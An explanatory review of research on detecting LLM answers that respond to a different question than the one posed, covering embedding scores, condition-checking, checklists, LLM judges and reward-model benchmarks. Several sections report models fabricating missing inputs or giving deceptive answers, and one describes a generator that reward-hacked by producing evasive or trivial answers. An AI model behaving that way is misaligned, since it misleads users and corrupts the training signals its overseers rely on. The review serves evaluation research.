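Without a fixed scale, one can still test whether a reply fits its own question better than it fits others. Alvarez and Morrier (2024) did this in *Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models*, using 58,343 exchanges between 2006 and 2021 from Question Period, when members of the Canadian House of Commons question government ministers.

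They started with an embedding model that other researchers had trained on questions and answers from online forums, and trained it further on 5% of the exchanges. In each training step, the model receives a batch of questions and answers and has to match them up. It estimates the probability that answer i belongs to question i as

P(aᵢ | qᵢ) = exp(α × sim(qᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(α × sim(qᵢ, aⱼ))

where the sum covers all the answers in the batch and α is a fixed number that controls how sharply the model favours the closest match. Training raises this probability, which pulls each answer towards its own question and pushes it away from the others. The procedure needs no human labels. Afterwards, the similarity between a question and its answer serves as the measure of the answer's quality.

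This method picks out the answer given the question. Alvarez and Morrier also trained the reverse version, which picks out the question given the answer. Its scores correlated with the original ones at 0.959, so the direction makes little difference in this setting.

To validate the measure, Alvarez and Morrier labelled 500 exchanges by hand. Full replies had an average similarity of 0.627, intermediate replies 0.545 and non-replies 0.433. All the differences were statistically significant but small compared with the overall spread of scores, so the measure is better for comparing groups of answers than for judging single ones. Alvarez and Morrier use it to compare parties and topics, and did not aim to reproduce the labels, which reflect a different idea of quality.

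In one of the five lowest-scoring exchanges, a member asked how Canadians could trust the Prime Minister on China, and the reply congratulated four newly elected members. In the highest-scoring exchange, a member on the government's side asked about benefits for injured veterans and mentioned a monthly figure of $4,000 to $6,000. The parliamentary secretary thanked him and repeated the figure, so a reply can score well because the question already contained the answer. Alvarez and Morrier point out that many of the top exchanges look like planted questions, which governments arrange in advance to get good publicity.

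After a minister paid a friend $200,000 for a speech, another low-scoring reply defended the minister by saying that the work had taken two people several months. Alvarez and Morrier observe that such replies can seem passable to someone who knows the question, but that nobody could infer the question from them. Nobody could infer the question from a short, direct answer to an ordinary question either, so the measure will undervalue some of those answers too.

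Alvarez and Morrier considered whether their model might learn to link evasive answers to the questions they evade. They argue that pure evasion tends to lose all connection with the question, and that a reply one can still trace to its question is better described as rhetorical reframing. This distinction may be reasonable in a study of parliament, but it leaves out the hardest cases for detecting question substitution, because a reply to a neighbour question is easy to trace to the posed one.

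Whether ranking can catch such a reply depends on the other candidate questions. Suppose a detector uses the reverse version of the formula to compare "The drug cut hospital admissions by 20%" with four candidate questions, with α set to 20 and similarities invented for this example.

| Candidate question | Similarity to the reply | Probability with all four candidates | Probability without the admissions question |
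|---|---|---|---|
| Did the drug reduce deaths? | 0.71 | 8% | 96% |
| Did the drug reduce hospital admissions? | 0.83 | 91% | Not included |
| Did the drug cause side effects? | 0.55 | Under 1% | 4% |
| How much does the drug cost? | 0.40 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The raw similarity is 0.71 in both cases, and we can't tell whether that is high or low without knowing what is normal for the embedding model. The ranking is more informative. The posed question comes a distant second when all four candidates are included, which reveals the substitution, but if the admissions question is left out, the posed question ranks first by a wide margin and the reply looks responsive.

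Ranking also addresses the problem that Roychowdhury and colleagues found. If a different embedding model raised all the similarities by the same amount, the order would not change. But the results depend on the pool of candidates. Alvarez and Morrier note that the right match becomes harder to find as the pool grows, so rankings from pools of different sizes aren't comparable.

A random pool of parliamentary questions rarely contains a close neighbour of the posed question. It would be better for a detector to have a model write several neighbour questions, then check whether the reply fits any of them better than the posed one. Researchers have used neighbour questions to test LLM judges, but neither the Ragas studies nor Alvarez and Morrier tested this method. It would also need to allow for answers that are more specific than the question requires, since "Deaths fell by 12%" answers a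 yes-or-no question about whether deaths fell but fits a how-much question better.

### Rebuilding the problem, condition by condition

Similarity and ranking both reduce the comparison of two questions to a number. *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) spells out the differences instead. The method was meant to improve how models solve arithmetic problems, where they sometimes ignored a condition, invented one or answered a different question. In one example, explorers are 849 feet down a cave that is 1,218 feet deep, travelling at a speed of 17, and the problem asks how much farther they have to go. ChatGPT correctly calculated 369 feet, but then went on to answer "How long will it take?" and gave 22 units of time as its final answer.

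The method has four steps:

1. A model reads the solution and reconstructs the problem it appears to solve.
2. The model splits the original problem and the reconstructed one into lists of conditions.
3. It checks whether each condition in one list follows from the other list, and separately whether the two problems ask the same question.
4. If it finds a difference, it tells the solver what went wrong and asks for a revised solution.

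The solution may have left out any condition that appears only in the original question, and may have added any that appears only in the reconstruction.

The method's accuracy depends on how the model compares the two problems in the third step. In another problem, Rebecca has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles, and wants to split her eggs into groups of 3. The reconstructed problem asked how many groups of 3 one could make from all the items. When Xue and colleagues had the model compare the two problems as wholes, it answered that they were essentially the same. When it compared them one condition at a time, it identified that only the eggs were to be grouped. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the full method raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.0%, but using the whole-problem comparison instead lowered it to 74.2%.

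Xue and colleagues also examined 100 problems that ChatGPT had got wrong. By their own classification, 45 of the errors involved a changed problem.

| Error in the solution | Cases | Cases in which the method found the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 6 | 5 |
| Invented a condition | 31 | 16 |
| Answered a different question | 8 | 5 |
| Other, such as a slip in calculation | 55 | 0 |

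The method found 26 of the 45. The numbers in the rows most relevant to question substitution are very small. The sample contained only wrong answers, so we can't tell from it how often the method flags correct ones. False alarms are possible. A sound solution to the problem about eggs doesn't need to mention bananas or marbles, so a question reconstructed from it could leave them out, and the method might then treat them as overlooked.

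These historical results come from ChatGPT and a small Llama model, on problems that current models find easy. The comparison is still the most useful part of the work because it reveals differences such as "deaths" versus "admissions", which an average similarity hides. It requires a reply with enough detail to reconstruct the problem, so a reply of just "22" would not be enough.

Xue and colleagues call the last type of changed problem "question misinterpretation," but their method only compares texts, so it can't establish that the model misread the question. In the cave example, the model had already worked out the distance, so it may well have understood the question and lost track of it later.

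### Separating the answer from the question inside the model

All of these methods work from text. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, use a model's internal activity. Their method, question-answer orthogonal decomposition, begins with two long lists of numbers, or vectors, from each layer of the model. One vector, h_Q, records the model's state at the last word or word fragment of the question, and the other, h_A, records its state at the end of the answer. The method then removes from h_A the part that points in the same direction as h_Q:

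v = h_A − [(h_A · h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²] × h_Q

In two dimensions, if h_Q is (2, 0) and h_A is (3, 1), the part of h_A along h_Q is (3, 0) and the remainder v is (0, 1). The model's actual vectors have thousands of dimensions, so subtracting this one direction removes only a small share of what the model represents about the question.

Yao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the most informative layers and dimensions. One version used only the remainder, and another also used the question's own vector. They tested both on four open models and four question-answering benchmarks. They reported results as AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random incorrect answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, which is 50% for guessing.

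The version that included the question did best in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, scoring 90% to 92% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. The version with only the remainder was better at handling an unfamiliar subject. After training on three general benchmarks, it scored between 72% and 78% on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. This was 11 to 19 percentage points higher than the best earlier method of the same type for each model, a large gain. The gain of up to 21 points that Yao and colleagues highlight is over one particular earlier method. The check adds about 2% to the time needed to generate an answer and requires access to the model's internal states.

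Despite its title, the paper tested only the detection of factual errors and did not test question substitution. A wrong date for the first Super Bowl counts as an error in these benchmarks, even though it answers the question posed. The classifier may also have learned something simpler than how answers relate to questions. Yao and colleagues checked this on two models, where a classifier given only the question's vector scored 71% and 73% on BioASQ, compared with 77% and 78% for the remainder. Much of the signal could therefore come from how hard a question is for the model, which one can estimate before the model answers.

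There is no particular reason to expect the same remainder to reveal a substituted question. The subtraction discards the part of the answer most closely aligned with the question, and that part might help distinguish a reply about deaths from one about admissions. To test this, researchers would need to train the classifier only on true replies, some answering the posed question and others answering a neighbouring question.

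## Checking each requirement in the question

RCoT rebuilds a question from the answer, then compares it with the posed question one condition at a time. A simpler method lists what a response must do to answer the posed question and checks the response against each item. This works even when the response is only "No", because the checker can see the question.

Hao, Yu and You (2025) developed a version of this method in *Beyond Facts* to detect what they call *intent hallucination*, in which a response departs from the question even if everything in it is true. They distinguish two forms. In an *omission*, the response ignores part of the question. In a *misinterpretation*, it responds to something the question did not contain, such as an article the user forgot to attach. Both labels describe the text of a response, so a response can count as a misinterpretation even if the model detected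 that the article was missing and answered anyway.

### Computing the score

Their metric, CONSTRAINT SCORE, uses GPT-4o for three steps:

1. The model checks that the user has supplied everything the question refers to, then splits the question into requirements, which Hao and colleagues call intent constraints.
2. It sorts the requirements by importance. Requirements about subject, action, place or time are mandatory, qualifiers and quantities are important, and anything else, including exclusions, is optional.
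3. It marks each requirement as met or not met.

Mandatory requirements have a weight of 3, important ones 2 and optional ones 1. The score is then

score = 10 × (total weight of the requirements met) / (total weight of all the requirements)

Hao and colleagues treat a score of 9 or more as close adherence to the question, 7 to 8 as partial adherence, and anything lower as a major departure.

In their main example, a user asks for three explorers from Spain who circumnavigated the globe. GPT-4o's list includes Ferdinand Magellan, with the comment that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. One reasonable way to split the question is this:

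| Requirement | Type | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response names explorers | Mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| They are from Spain | Mandatory | 3 | No |
| They circumnavigated the globe | Mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| There are three of them | Important | 2 | Yes |

The score is 10 × 8/11, or about 7.3. Each mark is all or nothing, so a list of three explorers loses the same mark whether one or all three are Portuguese.

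The mark in the third row is generous, because Magellan died in the Philippines in 1521, before his expedition got home. A checker that took this into account would mark the row "No", and the score would fall to 4.5, even though the response would still be answering the same question. When a question asks for a list, the method mixes responsiveness with truth. Naming Magellan could be a false answer to the question about explorers from Spain or a reasonable answer to a looser question about explorers who sailed for Spain, and CONSTRAINT SCORE can't distinguish the two.

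Hao and colleagues chose the weights largely by intuition. They suggest that the weights also offset differences in how often each type of requirement occurs. But mandatory requirements are already the most common type, so giving them more weight increases the imbalance.

### What FAITHQA found

Hao and colleagues built FAITHQA, a benchmark of 20,068 queries, to provoke these failures. GPT-4 helped write the queries, and human experts checked them. Two of the four task types test for omission, using factual questions with several conditions and creative writing under rules such as a fixed number of words per line. The other two test for misinterpretation by leaving out something the model needs. In one, the model must use an article to judge how well a response answers a query, but the article, the response or the query is missing. In the other, it must relate or summarise three articles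 but receives only two.

The researchers tested seven models on samples of 150 queries per category and difficulty level. A response was perfect if it scored 10.

| Task | Perfect responses, GPT-4o | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 49% | 20–57% |
| Stories | 38% | 8–38% |
| Poems | 40% | 7–60% |
| Judging a response, one input missing | 9% | 7–29% |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 12% | 7–22% |
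| Summarising three articles, one missing | 6% | 4–11% |

The models did worst when something was missing, giving perfect responses between 4% and 29% of the time. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because an appendix breakdown puts Mistral-7B at about 2% on a task with missing inputs, while the main results put it between 11% and 23%.

Two of the conclusions also go further than the data. Hao and colleagues report that performance consistently falls as a question gains requirements, but Llama 3 70B gave more perfect responses to the harder culture questions (66%) than to the easier ones (48%). They also conclude that fact-checking is less effective for larger models. Their evidence is that a smaller share of the larger models' flawed responses were factually accurate. If anything, that would make fact-checking more effective. Still, at least 30% of GPT-4o's flawed responses to factual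 questions were accurate in every subject tested, so a fact-checker would have missed many flawed responses.

When an input was missing, models often changed the task to fit the inputs they had. In one example, GPT-4o had to judge how well a response answered a query, but the query was missing. It praised the response as a clear summary of the article, in effect answering "Does this summarise the article?" instead.

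When FAITHQA asked models to compare three articles but supplied only two, they usually invented the third. This accounted for 81% to 95% of GPT-4o's flawed responses, depending on the subject. Sometimes the model stated that the third article was hypothetical. Inventing an article is closer to fabrication than to question substitution, because the model still attempts the comparison the user asked for. FAITHQA's scores combine fabrication and question substitution.

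### Missing inputs in later models

All seven models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model. Developers have since trained models to notice when information is missing. When training GPT-5, OpenAI removed important content from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers to 9% of test questions about charts it had not received, compared with 87% for the older o3.

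*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models with questions about images in 20 subject areas, but supplied no images. On average, the models confidently described details of the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. With instructions typical of benchmark tests, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models acknowledged a missing image in only 9.2% of their answers, though some of the questions may have been answerable from the text alone.

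Gaps in text may be easier to notice. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test that withheld half of the user's final message in 50 medical conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a confident answer without flagging the gap in 6% of cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 28%. These rates depend on the judge, GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models tested. These experiments show that the problem persists in models released long after 2024, but not how current models would score on FAITHQA, because none of them repeats its tasks with articles.

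### Agreement with human scores

To validate CONSTRAINT SCORE, Hao and colleagues compared it with human scores for 1,000 responses, half to factual questions and half to creative writing tasks. Its mean squared error was 0.50 (a typical error of about 0.7 points), compared with 4.72 (about 2.2 points) when GPT-4o rated each response directly from 1 to 10.

The comparison favours CONSTRAINT SCORE, so this win is less decisive than it looks. The human graders had instructions to split each question into requirements, mark each one and calculate the same score. The low error therefore shows that GPT-4o can carry out the procedure much as people do, but not that the procedure agrees with people who simply decide whether a response answered the question. The prompt for the direct rating also included instructions to identify the requirements and check each one, so the experiment didn't compare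 working with a list to working without one. None of the 1,000 responses came from the tasks with missing inputs.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a list can help. Fox and colleagues made flawed copies of accurate medical consultation notes, some with a fact removed and others with something added or altered. LLM judges scored the flawed copy below the original 79% to 94% of the time if it contained an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time if a fact was missing, when guessing would give 50%. They suggest that the open question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to check.

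They then had a model list the facts in the consultation and check the note for each one. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with missing facts and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt for the same work flagged 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Judges without a list had not flagged incomplete notes reliably more often than complete ones, so both methods were an improvement, though they still missed most of the flawed notes. Checking an answer to a question should be easier, since most questions have far fewer requirements than a consultation has facts.

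Evidence from general tasks is more mixed. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, supplying a checklist only when the judge's repeated verdicts were inconsistent. This selective use brought significant gains in 20 combinations when the judge chose between two responses, but in none when it rated a single response. Single ratings are closer to what a detector does, because it usually has only one response to check.

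### Writing the wrong list

Marking a requirement as met or not met seems relatively easy. GPT-4o did this with 98% accuracy in a check by Hao and colleagues. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricBench* that listing the requirements is harder.

They selected 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, in many of which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human experts wrote a short list of yes-or-no requirements for each prompt without seeing the responses. LLM judges then chose the better response under three conditions:

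| Judge | No list | Its own list | Experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Three of these judges gained only two or three percentage points from their own lists, but the experts' lists added at least another 22. Across five methods of generating lists, the models recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' requirements. More than half of the requirements they wrote matched nothing on the experts' lists. Generating more lists for each prompt barely helped. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary questions. Furuhashi and colleagues used tasks with explicit instructions, such as to write a letter of about 250 words, and found that over half of the items on human and generated lists matched.

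One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how a bad list of requirements can lead a judge to approve question substitution. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The experts' list required the response to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's list focused on whether the arithmetic was right for whatever rate the response assumed. The judge therefore preferred a response that answered "What will the savings be at 3%?" to one that asked for the rate.

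A poor list can also be worse than none. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 57.0% to 50.6% accuracy on a preference benchmark when it used its own lists. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, stayed at about 68%. When the researchers had a model classify Qwen3-8B's failures, 34.2% involved a missing requirement and 24.1% a misdirected or overly rigid one.

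Yue and colleagues mainly blame the practice of writing the list without seeing the responses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the experts in *RubricBench* did the same and their lists worked well. Hiding the response also makes sense when looking for question substitution, because a model that has just read about hospital admissions might write a list that a reply about admissions would satisfy.

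Lists written by human experts also have faults. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined the physician-written criteria in HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. Five LLM judges, deciding by majority vote, found that 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the prompt implied. Some criteria also bundled several requirements. Dixit and Hosseini split those that gave full credit for meeting "at least one of the following" and regraded the same responses. Scores on the affected conversations fell by as much as 15.9 percentage points, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. In the drug example, a bundled requirement such as "reports deaths or another serious outcome" would let the reply about admissions pass.

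A second model can't yet reliably catch such faults. The LLM judges in that study largely agreed on whether a response met a criterion, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. But their average agreement on which criteria were faulty was only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault.

### Requirements the question leaves unstated

Some requirements follow from a question without being stated in it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes. In the car-wash question, the unstated requirement is that the car has to get there. A list based only on the wording might require a choice between driving and walking and a reason that takes the 50 metres into account, so "Walk, because it's so close" would get full marks.

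A model that overlooks the car when answering may well overlook it when writing the list. But writing the list might also help the model notice the car. Setting out the situation and the task first helped in Jo's experiment, though Jo didn't test lists.

A detector should include an unstated requirement only if a response could not answer the question without meeting it, as with the car. If the list for "Did the drug reduce deaths?" includes advice on side effects, a direct "No" will lose marks for leaving out something the user never asked about, and the score will measure helpfulness as well as responsiveness.

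### High scores for the wrong answer

Even a complete list of requirements can give a misleading total score. Suppose a checker splits "Did the drug reduce deaths?" into three mandatory requirements and marks each separately.

| Reply | Covers this drug | Covers deaths | Reports whether there was a fall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| "The drug cut hospital admissions by 20%." | Yes | No | Yes | 6.7 |
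| "The trial of this drug did not report whether deaths fell." | Yes | Yes | No | 6.7 |
| "Forty patients died in the trial, and the drug cut hospital admissions." | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |

The bare "No" correctly gets full marks. But the undisclosed substitution scores the same as the honest statement that the trial lacks the answer. The last reply mentions deaths and reports a fall, but not a fall in deaths, so it doesn't answer the question. It still gets full marks because the split requirements check for deaths and a fall separately.

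The total also becomes more forgiving as the question becomes more detailed. If a response fails one requirement of weight w and the total weight is W, then

score = 10 × (1 − w/W)

Suppose the user asks, "Did the drug reduce deaths within a year among patients over 65, compared with placebo?" This adds a mandatory requirement about time and two important qualifiers, bringing the total weight from 9 to 16. A reply that reports admissions instead of deaths but meets every other requirement now scores 8.1, up from 6.7, even though the substitution is the same.

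Violated exclusions are especially easy to under-penalize because they can count as optional. Another FAITHQA question asks for three Europeans, not born in England or Portugal, who sailed round the world before the 18th century. GPT-4o again offered Magellan, who was born in Portugal. If the list has three mandatory requirements, one quantity and one optional exclusion, and the checker marks only the exclusion as failed, the response scores 9.2, which counts as close adherence on Hao and colleagues' scale.

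FAITHQA's own averages show the same problem. When GPT-4o had to summarise three articles and one was missing, only 6% of its responses were perfect, but its average score was 7.6.

Judges can make a similar mistake even when they don't use a formula. In another *RubricBench* example, the experts' list required the name of a real quarterback from the NFL, the American professional football league. The judge noted that both responses failed this requirement, then chose one because it met four of the five items.

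One remedy is to make the defining requirement a condition for passing, and use the total only to compare responses that pass. For the drug question, that requirement has to be something like "states whether the drug reduced deaths", because the reply about forty deaths would pass if it were only "covers deaths". But the stricter requirement restates the posed question, so to check it, a judge has to decide whether the response answers the question as a whole.

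## Asking a model to judge whether the question was answered

You can ask an LLM judge whether a response answers the question as a whole, without writing a list of requirements or supplying the correct answer. But polish, length and detail also affect the judge's verdict. Clear instructions help a great deal, and the best judges are now good at picking the one responsive reply out of a group. It is less certain how well they judge a single reply.

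### One response, two or several

A detector usually has a single response to judge. The judge may answer yes or no, or give a rating, for instance from 1 to 10.

Most tests of judges use pairs of responses instead. The order of the responses can sway the verdict, so researchers usually ask twice and swap them the second time. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* that Falcon-180B-Chat, an open model, gave the same verdict in both orders for only 12% of pairs when it reasoned before answering. GPT-4 did so for about 91% with a plain prompt.

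Asking a judge to choose between two responses also hides cases in which both fail. Suppose the question is whether a drug reduced deaths, and one response gives hospital admissions while the other gives side effects. A judge that has to name a winner will pick one of them, although neither answers the question.

A judge choosing among more than two responses can read them all together and pick one, or rate each separately and pick the highest-rated. Reward models normally rate each response separately. Guessing gives 50% accuracy with two responses and 25% with four, so scores from two-response and four-response tests aren't directly comparable.

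### What the prompt has to say

A judge without specific instructions will tend to assess general quality. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) gave more than a hundred models a typical prompt. It instructs the judge to choose the best response and, for harmless requests, to prioritise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. These criteria are reasonable for ranking chatbots, but the prompt gives no rule for weighing whether a response answers the question against its detail or helpfulness. For example, if the question is about deaths, the judge might have to compare "No" with three accurate, detailed paragraphs about hospital admissions. Only "No" answers the question, but the paragraphs are more detailed and perhaps more helpful.

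Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote a much narrower prompt in *Hallucination Self-Play*. The judge must decide whether an answer is evasive, considering only whether it addresses the question and not whether the background details are correct. Both worked examples in the prompt use the same question, which asks for the year of death of the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy.

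One answer names the chemist as William Crookes and describes him as prominent in the mid-19th century, but gives no year of death, so it should be labeled "evasive". The other answer gives 1905 as the year he died. The correct year is 1919, but this answer should be labeled "not evasive" because it gives what the question asked for. These examples show the difference between answering a question and answering it correctly more clearly than a definition alone would.

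The prompt would still need changes before it could detect question substitution in general. It defines an evasive answer as one that does not directly give what the question asks for and offers something vague, generic or partial instead. "The drug cut hospital admissions by 20%" meets the first condition, but it is neither vague nor generic. The instruction for choosing a label omits the second condition, so any answer without the required information counts as evasive. A judge that follows this instruction would probably flag the reply about admissions, but it would probably also flag "The trial did not record deaths", which is honest and may be the best reply available.

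A general detector therefore needs more than two labels. For the question "Did the drug reduce deaths?", a prompt could define them like this:

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | The reply settles the question as worded, even if it is false or very short | "No." |
| Openly leaves it unanswered | The reply makes clear that it does not answer, whatever else it adds | "The trial did not record deaths, but admissions fell by 20%." |
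| Corrects the question | The reply denies something the question takes for granted | "The patients in this trial received no drug." |
| Answers another question | The reply gives other information and does not acknowledge the gap | "The drug cut hospital admissions by 20%." |

The prompt should also contain the rules that any detector needs for partial answers and answers by implication. These labels are only examples, and a developer would have to test them against human judgements. Researchers have tested related prompts on politicians' evasive answers.

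### Evasion as a way to cheat in training

Yang and colleagues needed their prompt because a model they were training had learned to evade questions. Their system trains a detector of unsupported claims by setting it against a generator, which tries to write unsupported claims that the detector will miss. Both start as copies of the same model. The generator's training works as follows:

1. The generator receives a question and some documents, and writes an answer that is meant to be plausible but wrong.
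2. The detector examines the answer ten times. If it catches the error in a share r of those attempts, the generator's reward is 1 − r. If it never catches the error, the reward is 0, because an impossible example would teach the detector nothing.
3. An automatic check tries to confirm that the answer really is wrong. An answer passes if it omits the correct answer, or if it names something that appears in neither the question nor the documents.
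4. Answers that earn a reward become training examples for the detector, with the label "hallucinated".

An evasive answer can pass the third step. The description of Crookes as a prominent chemist passes because it omits the year 1919, even though it may contain nothing false. The detector is therefore unlikely to flag it. If it does so in only one attempt out of ten, the generator receives a reward of 0.9, close to the maximum. Yang and colleagues found that the generator learned to exploit this by giving trivial or meaningless answers or refusing to answer. Such answers would enter the detector's training data under the wrong label and train it to treat true but unresponsive statements as false.

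They gave a reward of −1 to every refusal and every trivial or evasive answer. A keyword search found the refusals, and the original model found the others using the prompt about evasion.

In a test on 500 questions, 277 answers earned a positive reward without the penalty and 91 with it. Yang and colleagues also checked ten answers from each version by hand and found nine genuine hallucinations with the penalty and seven without it. A difference of two answers is weak evidence that the penalty improved the data, and neither comparison measures how often the judge was right about evasion. The case is more useful for showing how the problem arises, since the reward favoured answers in which a fact-checker found little wrong, and an answer can achieve that by not addressing the question.

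### LLMBar, the first direct test

LLMBar (Zeng et al., 2023) tests whether judges notice when a response follows the wrong instruction. In each of its 419 pairs, one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it in a way people can verify. Earlier benchmarks for judges relied on general human preferences, and in two of them annotators agreed on only 63% and 66% of pairs.

The most relevant part is a set of 134 pairs called NEIGHBOR, which Zeng and colleagues built in five steps:

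1. They took an instruction from an existing dataset and searched the same dataset for the most similar one whose cosine similarity stayed below a threshold, so that the two would differ in meaning.
2. A fairly weak model, based on LLaMA-7B, answered the original instruction.
3. For the competing response, they took the dataset's own answer to the *similar* instruction, which a stronger model or a person had written.
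4. They showed both responses to four judges based on ChatGPT, in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right.
5. They checked the remaining pairs by hand, and edited or removed any without a clearly better response.

The judge thus has to choose between a plain answer to the posed question and a more polished answer to a neighbour question. GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the prompt:

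| What GPT-4 had to work with | Correct on NEIGHBOR |
|---|---|
| A plain request to pick the better response | 64.2% |
| Explicit rules | 78.7% |
| Rules, with reasoning before the verdict | 75.0% |
| Rules and its own answer to the question, as a reference | 80.6% |
| Rules and its own list of criteria for a good answer | 83.2% |
| Rules, its own criteria and its own reference answer | 85.4% |

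With the plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 93.5% on 100 ordinary pairs from the same benchmark, but it did much worse when only the less polished response followed the instruction.

The rules alone removed about 40% of GPT-4's errors on NEIGHBOR. One rule is to prioritise whether a response "honestly executes the instruction", which makes responsiveness the main criterion. GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the substitutions it let through under the plain prompt, but had been giving more weight to other criteria.

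The self-written criteria resemble the lists of requirements that GPT-4o writes for CONSTRAINT SCORE. They helped more here than models' own lists usually did in *RubricBench*, perhaps because an answer to a different instruction violates even obvious requirements. The reference answer instead gives the judge an example of an answer to the posed question. It will not help if the judge would make the same mistake itself, such as recommending a walk to the car wash.

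Asking GPT-4 to reason first made it slightly less accurate than giving it the rules alone. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often favoured the superficially better response even more strongly. A judge explaining its choice can easily find merits in a well-organised reply, but has to look harder to notice that the reply answers a different question. This finding comes from a June 2023 model that wrote brief reasoning on request, and it may not hold for current models, which are trained to reason at length.

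To check the labels, pairs of experts who had not built the benchmark judged 80 of its items and agreed on 94% of them. They agreed on 57 out of 60 items designed to mislead. These figures cover several kinds of item, so there is no separate human score for NEIGHBOR.

LLMBar is now outdated as a measure of what judges can do. The fourth step kept only pairs that misled ChatGPT at least half the time, so even in 2023 the 64.2% figure did not estimate how often GPT-4 would have caught a substitution in ordinary use.

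Reward models did far worse. Two that Zeng and colleagues tested chose correctly on 17.9% and 38.1% of the NEIGHBOR pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. The first model could tell the responses apart, but it favoured the answer to the wrong question so consistently that reversing its verdicts would have scored 82.1%, close to GPT-4's best results. The filter may account for some of this, since it kept pairs that other automatic judges with similar biases had misjudged.

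Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, included the same pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark on which they tested more than 80 models. Its Chat Hard section has 456 pairs, including all 134 from NEIGHBOR. The best open model scored 76.8% on that section. Another open model, Starling-RM-34B, scored 96.9% on ordinary chat pairs but only 57.2% on Chat Hard, where guessing would score about 50%.

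This also affects training, because developers use reward models to train other models. A reward model that favours a polished answer to a neighbour question will reward the model being trained for substituting questions.

### Picking one reply out of four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to that benchmark, has a larger test of the same ability, a section called Focus with 495 prompts. Most of the benchmark's prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. For each Focus prompt, the researchers had a language model make small changes to the wording and collected answers to the altered versions. The judge sees the original prompt, one ordinary answer to it, and three answers to altered prompts.

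In one example, a user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. One response sets out the arguments on each side. The other three describe the bombings' influence on international relations, their environmental effects, and the change in American public opinion. All four are on topic, so a check for keywords or general relevance would probably pass them all.

Some of the 2025 scores were as follows:

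| Model | Type | Correct on Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 98.4% |
| LMUnit, based on Llama 3.1 70B | LLM judge | 97.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 80.5% |

Guessing gives 25%, so even the lowest of these scores is good. To compare them roughly with scores on pairs, suppose a judge has the same probability p of preferring the right response to each of the three wrong ones, and that the three comparisons are independent. It then picks the right response with probability p³. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.5% would correspond to a p of about 93%, and Claude Opus 4's 86.2% to about 95%. The comparisons are unlikely to be independent, because a weak right response will tend to lose all three.

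These judges had an easier task than GPT-4 had on NEIGHBOR. Malik and colleagues did not remove the pairs that judges found easy. They also drew the Focus responses from one pool of eight models instead of pairing a weak model with a strong one, so the design did not make the wrong answers more polished.

Surprisingly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the newer Claude Opus 4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the larger Pro. The method of asking may partly explain this. Malik and colleagues had each general-purpose model choose among all four responses and, separately, rate each response on its own from 1 to 10, then published the better result. When models rated responses separately, they often gave several the same rating. A correct response that tied with one other earned half a point.

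Training data had a large effect on reward models. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on two collections of human and machine preferences. The best version scored 71.3% on Focus with one collection and 93.7% with the other. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained on the first collection, scored 63.2%. So the ability to notice an answer to the wrong question depends on whether the training examples reward it, and does not simply come with size.

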